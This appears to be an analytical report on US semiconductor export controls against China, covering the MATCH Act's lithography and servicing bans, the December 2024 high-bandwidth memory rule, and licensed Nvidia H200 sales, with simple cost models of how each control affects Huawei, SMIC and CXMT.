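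A single waiver could extend the deadline by up to 90 days, but only if an ally was already taking verifiable steps to align. Chinese fabs would then have as long as eight months to stockpile machines and spare parts. If an ally aligned later, Washington could lift its own controls on that country's exports. The act would expire after five years, although the Commerce Department has standing authority to keep similar controls in place.

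The bill's sponsors have since removed some restrictions after objections from allies and American companies, but kept the countrywide ban on immersion DUV machines, according to the Reuters report *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. In July lawmakers moved to attach the bill and two others on AI chips to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing protested, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Support grew in November after allegations linking Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese spy. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes the Speaker of the House on a growing consensus for limits on chip exports.

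On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the plan. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators had by then softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. The effect of this change depends on whether the Commerce Department presumes denial or judges each request on its merits. The bill's passage is also uncertain. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the bill too broad and thought it might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time.

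### Who gains and who loses in China

In the running example, an accelerator sells for 100 and its maker pays 20 for wafers. Suppose tool controls raise the price of wafers by 50 percent. The maker now pays 30, and its value added falls from 40 to 30. In Corden's formula, the effective rate falls by

0.2 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

A 10 percent increase in accelerator prices would offset this. In a market closed to foreign accelerators, the maker can pass on most of the cost, as in the memory example. With the same assumptions, the price rises by x percent, where x = 25 − 2.5x, so x is about 7. The maker's value added also falls by about 7 percent instead of 25. So while the accelerator ban is in force, restricting tools does little to make Huawei's accelerator business less profitable. It mainly limits how many accelerators Huawei can make.

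SMIC might profit from a ban on sales of new machines. Such a ban mainly makes wafers more expensive by preventing anyone from adding capacity, so SMIC would collect the higher price on every wafer from the machines it already owns, just as owners of old Nvidia servers gained from the shortage of accelerators. A ban on servicing mainly raises SMIC's own costs, because yields fall and machines break down, and SMIC gains nothing if wafers become more expensive for that reason.

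A ban on foreign tools protects Chinese toolmakers from competition, but the MATCH Act would also raise the cost of their components. Suppose a toolmaker sells a machine for 100 and buys components for 50, so its value added is 50. If the ban lets it charge 150, its value added doubles to 100, an effective rate of protection of 100 percent. If the Act also doubles the cost of components to 100, value added falls back to 50 and the effective rate is zero. A lithography machine also needs extremely precise lenses, lasers and stages, and a toolmaker that can't buy these anywhere may have nothing to sell at any price.

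### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

Rhodium Group's figures show Chinese toolmakers gaining ground in everything except lithography, but a fab with domestic etching and deposition tools still cannot make chips without a lithography machine. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. The machine was designed for 28-nanometre chips but could make more advanced ones through repeated exposure. A fab cannot rely on it until it runs for long periods with few faults and aligns its exposures precisely.

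Three months later Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines in 2019. The Shenzhen team should need much less time, since it knows which design works and has engineers who have built one before. But ASML also relied on specialised suppliers, above all Zeiss in Germany for its mirrors, and China has to replace those suppliers as well.

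In *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the Chinese industry official Xiang Ligang gives a similar period for lithography in general. He expects Chinese machines to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Both forecasts come from people with reasons to sound confident, so they are better read as early dates. Even so, they fall within the five years the MATCH Act would be in force. A ban on DUV machines would probably have most of its effect before about 2030, while the EUV ban could matter for longer.

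### Why tool controls act slowly

A ban on selling accelerators reduces the restricted state's computing capacity relative to its rival's almost immediately, because an accelerator becomes uneconomic in perhaps five years, as newer ones do the same work with less electricity. A ban on selling lithography machines works more slowly, since fabs keep running the ones they have and lose only the capacity they would have added. But its effect lasts longer. A well-maintained lithography machine can print wafers for 20 years or more, so one that China does not get in 2027 would still have been making chips in the 2040s.

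A simple model illustrates the delay. It assumes that Chinese fabs have 300 DUV machines, would add 50 a year without controls, as they have in recent years, and make accelerators in proportion to the number of machines. Each accelerator is assumed to last five years. Under a sales ban, the number of machines stays at 300. If the leading state also stops servicing, the model assumes that a fifth of the remaining machines fall out of use each year. The table gives the shortfall compared with no control.

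| Years after the control | Yearly output, sales ban | Accelerators in use, sales ban | Yearly output, sales and servicing ban | Accelerators in use, sales and servicing ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14% | −4% | −31% | −9% |
| 3 | −33% | −17% | −66% | −35% |
| 5 | −45% | −33% | −82% | −64% |

After a year, the sales ban has reduced the stock of accelerators by only 4 percent, because most of those in use predate it. By the fifth year the reduction reaches a third, and it would keep growing. Such a control does little for a leader that wants to slow down next year, but it could hold back a rival considerably in the early 2030s.

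Withdrawing service works faster because it reduces existing capacity, but its effect depends on how quickly the machines would fail, which nobody outside the industry knows well. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that DUV machines need constant attention from the engineers who build them, and that without it Huawei's machines could become obsolete within a few years. Critics of the bill cited by IO+ expect Chinese chipmakers to take their machines apart, modify them and copy them. A fab with several machines of one type can also use one for spare parts. If Chinese engineers could keep the annual loss to 5 percent, the number of working machines would fall from 300 to about 232 in five years, and the servicing ban would add much less to the sales ban than the table shows.

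The model also assumes that all 300 machines make accelerators. Many make memory, phone processors and other chips, so the Chinese government could respond to a shortage by giving accelerators a larger share of the remaining capacity. This would protect AI developers for some years but leave fewer chips for other users, and it is probably the biggest reason to expect a smaller effect on AI than on the chip industry as a whole.

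### The Dutch objection and ASML's warning

The Dutch foreign ministry objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders. It holds that each country should set its own export rules, and a spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*). The foreign trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington in the second week of December to try to stop the bill. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

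Representative John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the MATCH Act who chairs the House committee on China, argues that the Netherlands and the United States have the same security interest. Supporters add that Washington has already tried consultation. ChinaTalk notes that the United States used to adopt stricter controls first and give the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. Congress, it says, now considers this grace period over. American toolmakers cannot sell some products to China that their foreign competitors still can.

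These replies explain why Congress is impatient, but they don't answer the Dutch objection. Under the bill, the Dutch government can enforce the restrictions itself or let Washington do it, but it can't choose weaker ones. The bill's American critics also point out that Washington let Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. An ally that gives up tool sales may reasonably ask why an American company should go on selling the finished chips. Under Chinese decrees adopted in 2026, foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions can also face heavy penalties, so ASML could break the law in one country or the other whatever it does.

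ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in this conclusion, because it expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, but the economic argument is sound. Chinese fabs that can buy from ASML have little reason to risk their output on an unproven local machine. If they can't buy from ASML, they have to try the local machine, and their engineers then find the faults that the toolmaker needs to correct. That experience may be worth more to a new toolmaker than the higher price it can charge.

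Moolenaar replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market in any case. The record partly supports this. China was already testing its own DUV machine and had built its EUV prototype when Congress received the bill, so the Act cannot have caused either. But the EUV project followed an EUV ban, and it's hard to know how much money and talent it would have attracted if ASML had been free to sell EUV machines to China. The Act would most likely lead China to produce its own DUV machines somewhat sooner, while reducing Chinese chip output in the meantime. That may be a good trade if the lead matters in the next five years, but ASML's warning carries more weight if the lead has to last into the late 2030s.

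### Do allies hold together? The record of CoCom

The United States and its allies tried something similar during the Cold War. From 1949, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) agreed on technologies that its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. CoCom operated by informal agreement, without a treaty, until 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, finds its record mixed.

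In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. That would be a very long lead in AI. But the CIA revealed shortly afterwards that weak enforcement had helped the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The study also attributes much of the Soviet lag to an economy that could not make good use of the technology it obtained. Chinese companies are much better at using such technology, so the same controls would probably delay China less.

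CoCom's best-known failure involved machine tools. In 1987 American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers. Investigators traced the propellers to advanced milling machines that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold in violation of CoCom's rules. Two companies in allied countries had undone a control that depended on many governments, and the United States found out only after the submarines were at sea.

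Lithography machines would be harder to sell in secret because very few companies make them, they are enormous, and the maker's engineers have to install each one. The EUV ban has held since 2019 partly because there is only one supplier and its government agreed. CoCom's other problem, the steady growth of its lists, applies more directly. American officials moved from controlling products to controlling the knowledge of how to make them, and as the controls widened, allies and companies had more reason to evade them. Controls on China have similarly expanded from EUV to the best DUV machines, and the MATCH Act would add older machines, components and maintenance.

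According to the study, cooperation is also harder today because China is less of a direct threat to most American allies than the Soviet Union was and far more important to them as a customer. CoCom has no good successor, since the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 includes Russia among its 42 members and lets each member decide what to sell. When Washington tried to force its partners to comply during the Cold War, it caused political crises within its alliances.

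The US government has more leverage over ASML than it had over most Cold War exporters, so an American order would probably stop new DUV sales even if the Dutch government objected. A ban on servicing would be harder to enforce, because customs officers can find a machine that weighs many tonnes more easily than an engineer who helps a Chinese fab over a video call. It would depend much more on the Dutch and Japanese governments' willingness to investigate their own companies, which they are less likely to do for a rule they regard as illegitimate.

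## High-bandwidth memory: the December 2024 control

Tool controls limit how many processors SMIC can make for Huawei. Since December 2024 the United States has also restricted China's access to the HBM that goes beside them. This control could take effect sooner than a tool control because Chinese firms could not yet make HBM in volume and would have little once their stocks ran out.

### Why accelerators need stacked memory

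A language model writes its answer one word fragment (token) at a time, and the accelerator reads the model's weights from memory for each new token. If it has to read 100 gigabytes each time, Huawei's Ascend 950DT, whose memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, can read the weights 40 times a second. The Ascend 950PR has the same processor, but its memory delivers only 1.6 terabytes a second, so it can read them only 16 times a second. Slow memory matters less when the model reads a user's prompt, because the accelerator can process many tokens each time it reads the weights.

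HBM is fast because thousands of short wires connect it to the processor. To make it, manufacturers etch deep holes through ordinary memory chips (DRAM), fill the holes with copper, grind the wafers down to tens of micrometres, and bond eight or 12 chips into a stack. Losses compound across these steps. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) assumes that 35 percent of CXMT's chips for HBM work and that 70 percent of its output survives stacking, for a combined yield of about 25 percent. Even the leading makers still lose some 12-chip stacks to cracks and heat.

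Only a DRAM maker can easily start producing high-bandwidth memory, and by 2016 only three large ones were left: Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Four decades of patents and investment protected them. CXMT, founded that year in the Chinese city of Hefei, licensed the patents of Qimonda, a German company that went bankrupt in 2009, and hired engineers from Qimonda and other foreign firms. The city's investment funds paid for about 80 percent of the first phase. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025 but still had an accumulated deficit of about $5 billion.

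### What the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gave sellers until 31 December 2024 to comply with the new memory controls. They apply to memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which every HBM stack then in production did. A stack of 100 square millimetres reaches this limit at 200 gigabytes a second, and each of the four stacks in an Ascend 950DT delivers about 1,000. The bureau set the limit per square millimetre so that chip designers could not evade it by using more, smaller stacks.

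Most HBM comes from South Korea, so the control depends on the foreign direct product rule, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes it will deny licences for buyers headquartered in China and approve them for foreign companies' sites there. Shipments to Chinese companies' sites in other countries also need a licence.

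An exception allows American and allied firms to send less advanced HBM to packaging plants in China for use in chips below the accelerator thresholds. If a Chinese company runs the plant, the finished chips must go back to the seller, which counts the stacks in them. If more than 1 percent are missing and the seller can't find out why, it must tell the bureau within 60 days.

The memory control does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor. The rules for finished accelerators cover those sales instead, so licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 also bring HBM into China. The bureau considered these rules sufficient, but intermediaries seem to have found a gap between them and the memory control. According to Wang and colleagues, some intermediaries ship HBM in partly assembled modules that do not count as finished accelerators and may legally enter China. Buyers there can remove the memory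 and package it with Chinese processors.

### What expensive memory does to accelerator makers

In the running example, memory and value added each account for 40 of an accelerator's price of 100. If the control doubles the price of memory, the effective rate falls by

0.4 × 1.0 / 0.4 = 1.0, or 100 percentage points.

The maker now spends 80 on memory and 20 on wafers, which leaves no profit. Doubling the price of wafers, which cost half as much, would take off only 50 points. The larger an input's share of the cost, the more a given percentage increase in its price reduces profit.

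To keep its value added at 40, the maker would have to raise its own price by 40 percent. Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers made similar increases in September 2026, raising their accelerator prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose, according to a Reuters report summarised by Popa (2026) in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. Chinese cloud firms and model developers are therefore probably paying much of the higher memory cost.

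Memory's real share of the cost may be well below 40 percent. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT sells for about $20,000 and that smuggled HBM costs $15 per gigabyte, a deliberately low figure. At those prices, the chip's 96 to 144 gigabytes of memory cost $1,440 to $2,160, or 7 to 11 percent of its price. Memory would make up 40 percent of the larger version's price only if it cost about $56 per gigabyte. If memory is such a small share of the price, an accelerator maker can pay several times the normal rate for it and still make money. This may be why Chinese firms keep buying HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more, according to Reuters' sources.

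Even a cheap input can be a strong point of control if chipmakers cannot do without it, because a shortage limits how many accelerators they can make. Huawei has found a partial substitute for high-bandwidth memory. Its 950PR probably uses a version of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of the older Ascend 910C, so it is better suited to processing prompts than to generating answers. Substitution lets Huawei make more chips, but they are good at fewer tasks. New algorithms that read memory less often would weaken the control further, though they would also help Nvidia's customers.

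### Does memory limit Huawei's output?

In 2025 Huawei could still draw on its stocks of HBM. ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* points out that the US government had signalled the ban for nine months, which gave Chinese firms time to buy. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* cites an estimate of 11.4 million Samsung stacks, while Epoch AI puts the stockpile at about 13 million. Each 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so by these estimates there was enough for 1.4 to 1.6 million accelerators before packaging losses.

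Huawei had also obtained an estimated 2.9 million processors from TSMC despite export controls, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Each 910C uses two, so these would have been enough for about as many accelerators as the memory. SMIC could make more processors once these ran out, but nobody in China could yet replace the HBM. By September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) had identified memory as the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

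Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends. It is the sum of what each source of memory could support:

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

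These figures are not equally reliable. The figure of 750,000 units for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The figure for the 910C depends on how much of the stockpile was left. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 166 million gigabytes, and had used about 122 million gigabytes by the end of 2025. The rest would be enough for 280,000 accelerators, and HBM smuggled in 2025 would be enough for another 150,000. If the stockpile was only 11.4 million stacks, the remainder would be enough for only about 150,000. The smuggling figures are even less reliable, because Epoch AI derived them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls them highly speculative.

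The estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM may also be too high. Epoch AI based it on estimates of CXMT's wafer production and assumed that an accelerator is finished five months after its memory wafer. But in late October, CXMT was still up to two months away from limited production of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, according to Popa. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. It may have an undisclosed supplier, or the real number of 950DTs may be lower than estimated.

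Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. That is weak confirmation, since half of the total comes from Huawei's plans. A more useful check is an earlier forecast, reported by Notebookcheck, that put 2026 output at about a million 910Cs because of shortages of memory and processors. Epoch AI's estimate for accelerators with HBM is 750,000, so both suggest that Huawei could get enough HBM for at most a million accelerators.

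All 1.5 million Ascends together would have about as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia produces in 2026. The case that memory is what holds Huawei back this year is fairly strong. Reuters' sources say Chinese designers cannot raise output because they lack advanced memory, and Huawei has designed half of its planned chips to use slower memory.

Memory should account for less of Nvidia's lead over Huawei by 2028. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and would get 2.7 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a total lead of nearly 200 to one. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia would have only 11 times as much HBM but would get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a total lead of about 100 to one. Huawei's weaker processors would then account for almost as much of the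 gap as its lack of memory.

### CXMT between two controls

The memory ban shelters CXMT from foreign competitors, but export controls on chipmaking tools make it harder for CXMT to use this advantage. The December 2024 rule also tightened those controls, adding machines that etch the holes through stacked chips and machines for making the capacitors in advanced DRAM.

The original 2022 tool controls covered CXMT's 18-nanometre memory. According to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a new formula for measuring memory cells took it out of their scope a year later, although CXMT had not changed its process. Applied Materials had by then earned more than $3 billion from the company.

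CXMT has kept growing. Wang and colleagues estimate that it could process 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expect about 350,000 by the end of 2026. They estimate that only 5,000 of these were for HBM in 2025 and expect 30,000, or 9 percent, at the end of 2026. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* relays a Korean press report that CXMT is converting about 20 percent of its DRAM output to HBM. The 9 percent estimate fits better with CXMT's filings, in which ordinary memory made up about 99 percent of 2025 revenue.

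Poor yields further reduce the amount of HBM CXMT gets from its small allocation. Reuters' sources say that 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. At SK Hynix's yield, CXMT would get almost three times as much HBM from the same wafers. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and it will probably cost more than comparable foreign memory.

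Tool controls probably explain part of this difference. Wang and colleagues consider stacking the main obstacle, but by their figures CXMT loses more chips before that stage. Perfect stacking would raise the overall yield from 25 to 35 percent, while getting 85 percent of the individual chips to work, which is normal for a mature process, would raise it to about 60 percent. CXMT can still import most of the machines for bonding chips, but the machines for making them face tighter controls. But TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributes the delay to Beijing's demands that memory makers use Chinese suppliers as well as to technical barriers.

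The memory ban is the main cause of China's present HBM shortage. If Washington lifted only that ban, Huawei could order HBM from South Korea immediately, and CXMT's yields would hardly matter for Chinese AI. The tool controls affect how long the shortage lasts, since CXMT would still need time to install machines and learn to use them if only those controls were lifted. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2028, about 12 percent of the world total.

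### Who pays when memory is scarce everywhere

The ban has coincided with a worldwide memory shortage, caused largely by demand from AI data centres. Wang and colleagues expect DRAM supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by more in 2027. In the first quarter of 2026, operating margins were 73 percent at SK Hynix, 81 percent at Samsung and 84 percent at Micron.

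Under the ban, a seller loses the difference between what a Chinese customer would have paid and what the next customer pays. Suppose a stack costs 60 to make and sells for 100. In a shortage, another buyer takes it for 100 and the seller loses nothing. In a glut, the next buyer may offer only 70, and the seller loses 30. The high prices on China's unofficial market do not add to this loss, since they exist only because of the ban. The shortage also makes the ban easier to enforce, because a company that can sell everything legally has little reason to risk violating it.

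Nvidia and other accelerator makers outside China benefit because they don't have to compete with Huawei for the same stacks. Even so, Nvidia is reducing the memory in its next flagship because of cost and limited supply. Chinese firms bear most of the cost of the ban, but they would have had to pay more in 2026 anyway. September's price increases reflect the worldwide shortage as well as the ban.

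The shortage makes HBM less attractive to CXMT, because a wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many usable bits as a wafer of HBM and currently earns a higher margin. CXMT had an operating margin of about 70 percent in early 2026 while selling almost no HBM, and its prospectus for a stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. High prices for ordinary memory offset some of the protection that the ban gives CXMT's HBM business, and Wang and colleagues expect the company to shift wafers to HBM partly because of government pressure. The shortage also funds CXMT's expansion, however. Its revenue was $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $8.6 billion in all of 2025.

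Memory prices have always moved in cycles. In the 2023 slump, CXMT spent more than twice as much making chips as it earned selling them. In another slump, Samsung and SK Hynix would have idle capacity and would want the Chinese sales that the ban prevents, while CXMT would have a much stronger reason to switch to HBM. Wang and colleagues think the current shortage could last until 2028. When it ends, the ban may cost South Korea more just as CXMT becomes able to replace more of the HBM that the ban blocks.

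## Accelerators: from the 2022 ban to licensed H200 sales

Tool and memory controls make it harder for Huawei to build accelerators, but the US control on finished accelerators helps Huawei by keeping its two strongest competitors, Nvidia and AMD, out of China. Washington has revised this control repeatedly since October 2022, sometimes to close a gap that Nvidia had found and sometimes to let sales resume. By late 2026 Beijing was restricting purchases of the same chips.

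### Four years of moving thresholds

The first rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connection to other chips. The US government measures processing power by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just above the 2022 limit of 4,800.

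Nvidia kept the processor but slowed the connection between chips. The resulting A800, and later the H800, exceeded only one of the two limits, so Chinese companies could buy them freely. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test, which ended sales of both products to China. It also began requiring licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.

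Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about a seventh of the H800's processing power but faster memory. That made it poor for training models but good for running them, because generating text depends mostly on memory speed. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then agreed that summer to license them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials responded by discouraging companies from buying the chip.

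| Nvidia chip | Legal sale to China | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | until October 2022 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| H800 | 2023, until October | 15,832 | 3.4 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025, later under licence | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H200 | under licence from January 2026 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | never | about 56,000 | 8.0 |

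President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) five weeks later. The H200 has the same processing power as the H800, so in this respect China regained roughly what it could buy in 2023, but Nvidia's best chips had improved a great deal since then. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the policy change reduced the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These figures compare individual chips, so the effect on the compute gap also depends on how many H200s China gets.

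### The terms of the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X. The bandwidth limit closes the gap that the H20 had used, though at a level far above the H20. To have an application reviewed on these terms, an exporter must certify that:

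- the exports will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users;
- the total processing power of the model shipped to China will not exceed 50 percent of what US customers have received for use at home since the model went on sale;
- the chips will not go to military users or serve military purposes, and no such user will get remote access to them;
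- the buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter has given the bureau a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment in the United States.

The 50 percent cap applies to each model separately and counts all past American sales. Since American buyers have largely moved on to Blackwells, the H200 cap is nearly fixed. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by a company that installs data-centre hardware, puts it at about 900,000 chips, or twice China's own production in 2026. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's output as equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Since the H200 has the same processing power as the H100, this suggests that the cap is closer to equal to China's production.

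Another condition applies if the buyer rents out its licensed H200s. The exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on model weights trained on those chips to users the licence does not name, unless the bureau agrees. Many Chinese labs could hardly comply, because they publish their weights for anyone to download. The bureau would know that a lab had published a model, but it would struggle to prove which chips it was trained on.

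The easier terms apply only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), the bureau still presumes it will deny shipments of the same chips from other countries. It also presumes denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so Alibaba has a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

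TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before it can send them to China, which allows Washington to tax them. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, a proclamation of 14 January, puts a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public agencies and several other domestic uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* therefore describes it as a tariff on chips not meant for use in the United States. The proclamation doesn't mention China or the H200, but it rules out "drawback", the refund that importers can usually claim on goods they export again. With drawback, Nvidia could have reclaimed the duty on nearly every chip it sent to China.

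### What Nvidia sold and what Beijing let in

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. If customs officers valued the chips at their sale price, the duty came to $600 million. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its sales forecast. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

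The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government was slower to approve the imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, The Information, a technology publication, had reported that the Chinese government might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, and wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors.

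These figures are hard to reconcile. Revenue of $2.4 billion from 600,000 chips would be $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. Most of the Hong Kong stock must therefore date from other quarters or still await payment, or the estimate is too high. Even so, it seems clear that Beijing's limit was stricter, since the American cap would have allowed several times as many H200s as Beijing was reportedly willing to admit.

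Nvidia also sells a weaker chip in China that complies with the export rules, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of these cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is more than 14 times Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October, though companies can cancel orders.

### How much the ban protects Huawei

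In the running example, an accelerator sells for 100 at world prices, and its maker pays 40 for memory and 20 for wafers. If a ban on foreign accelerators raises the local price by 50 percent, the maker's effective rate of protection rises by

0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, or 125 percentage points.

Its value added per accelerator goes from 40 to 90. The tool and memory controls can take all of this away:

| Controls in force | Accelerator price | Memory cost | Wafer cost | Value added | Effective rate |
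|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0% |
| Accelerators | 150 | 40 | 20 | 90 | 125% |
| Accelerators and tools | 150 | 40 | 30 | 80 | 100% |
| Accelerators, tools and memory | 150 | 80 | 30 | 40 | 0% |

Buyers pay 150 in every row except the first. A Chinese cloud firm that spent 60 of every 100 in revenue on accelerators now spends 90, so its value added falls by 75 percent. If it passes the increase on by raising its own prices 30 percent, it earns as much as before, but the model developer's value added falls by 45 percent. A chip ban on its own therefore protects Huawei and raises costs for its customers. Adding the input controls removes Huawei's gain, but its customers still pay the higher price.

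The zero in the last row assumes that the accelerator's price stays at 150 when inputs become more expensive and that memory makes up 40 percent of its price. But a maker in a closed market can pass on much of the increase, and Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's Ascend 950DT suggest that memory's share is about 10 percent. With memory at 10 and wafers still at 20, value added rises from 70 to 150 − 20 − 30 = 100, an effective rate of 43 percent. Even with all three controls in force, Huawei probably still earns more on each chip than it would under free trade.

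The assumed 50 percent price increase matches the largest that Huawei or any other Chinese chip designer made in September. Prices for smuggled Nvidia servers have risen much faster, so Huawei has much less protection from competition than the black-market price of a Blackwell would imply. The millions of RTX Pro cards on order should reduce that protection further.

Licensed H200 sales partly reverse the price increase caused by the ban. Suppose they reduce the increase from 50 to 20 percent while the other controls stay in place. With the original cost shares, the maker earns 120 − 80 − 30 = 10 per accelerator, 75 percent less than under free trade. Selling chips to Huawei's customers while withholding tools and memory from Huawei is the worst combination for Huawei, but it also gives Chinese labs the most computing power in the short run.

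### Would sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia's main argument for selling to China relies on this damage to Huawei. Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's chips write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to adapt that software to run on Huawei's chips. Each sale also denies Huawei an order and the experience that comes with it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the H200 rule on similar grounds, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

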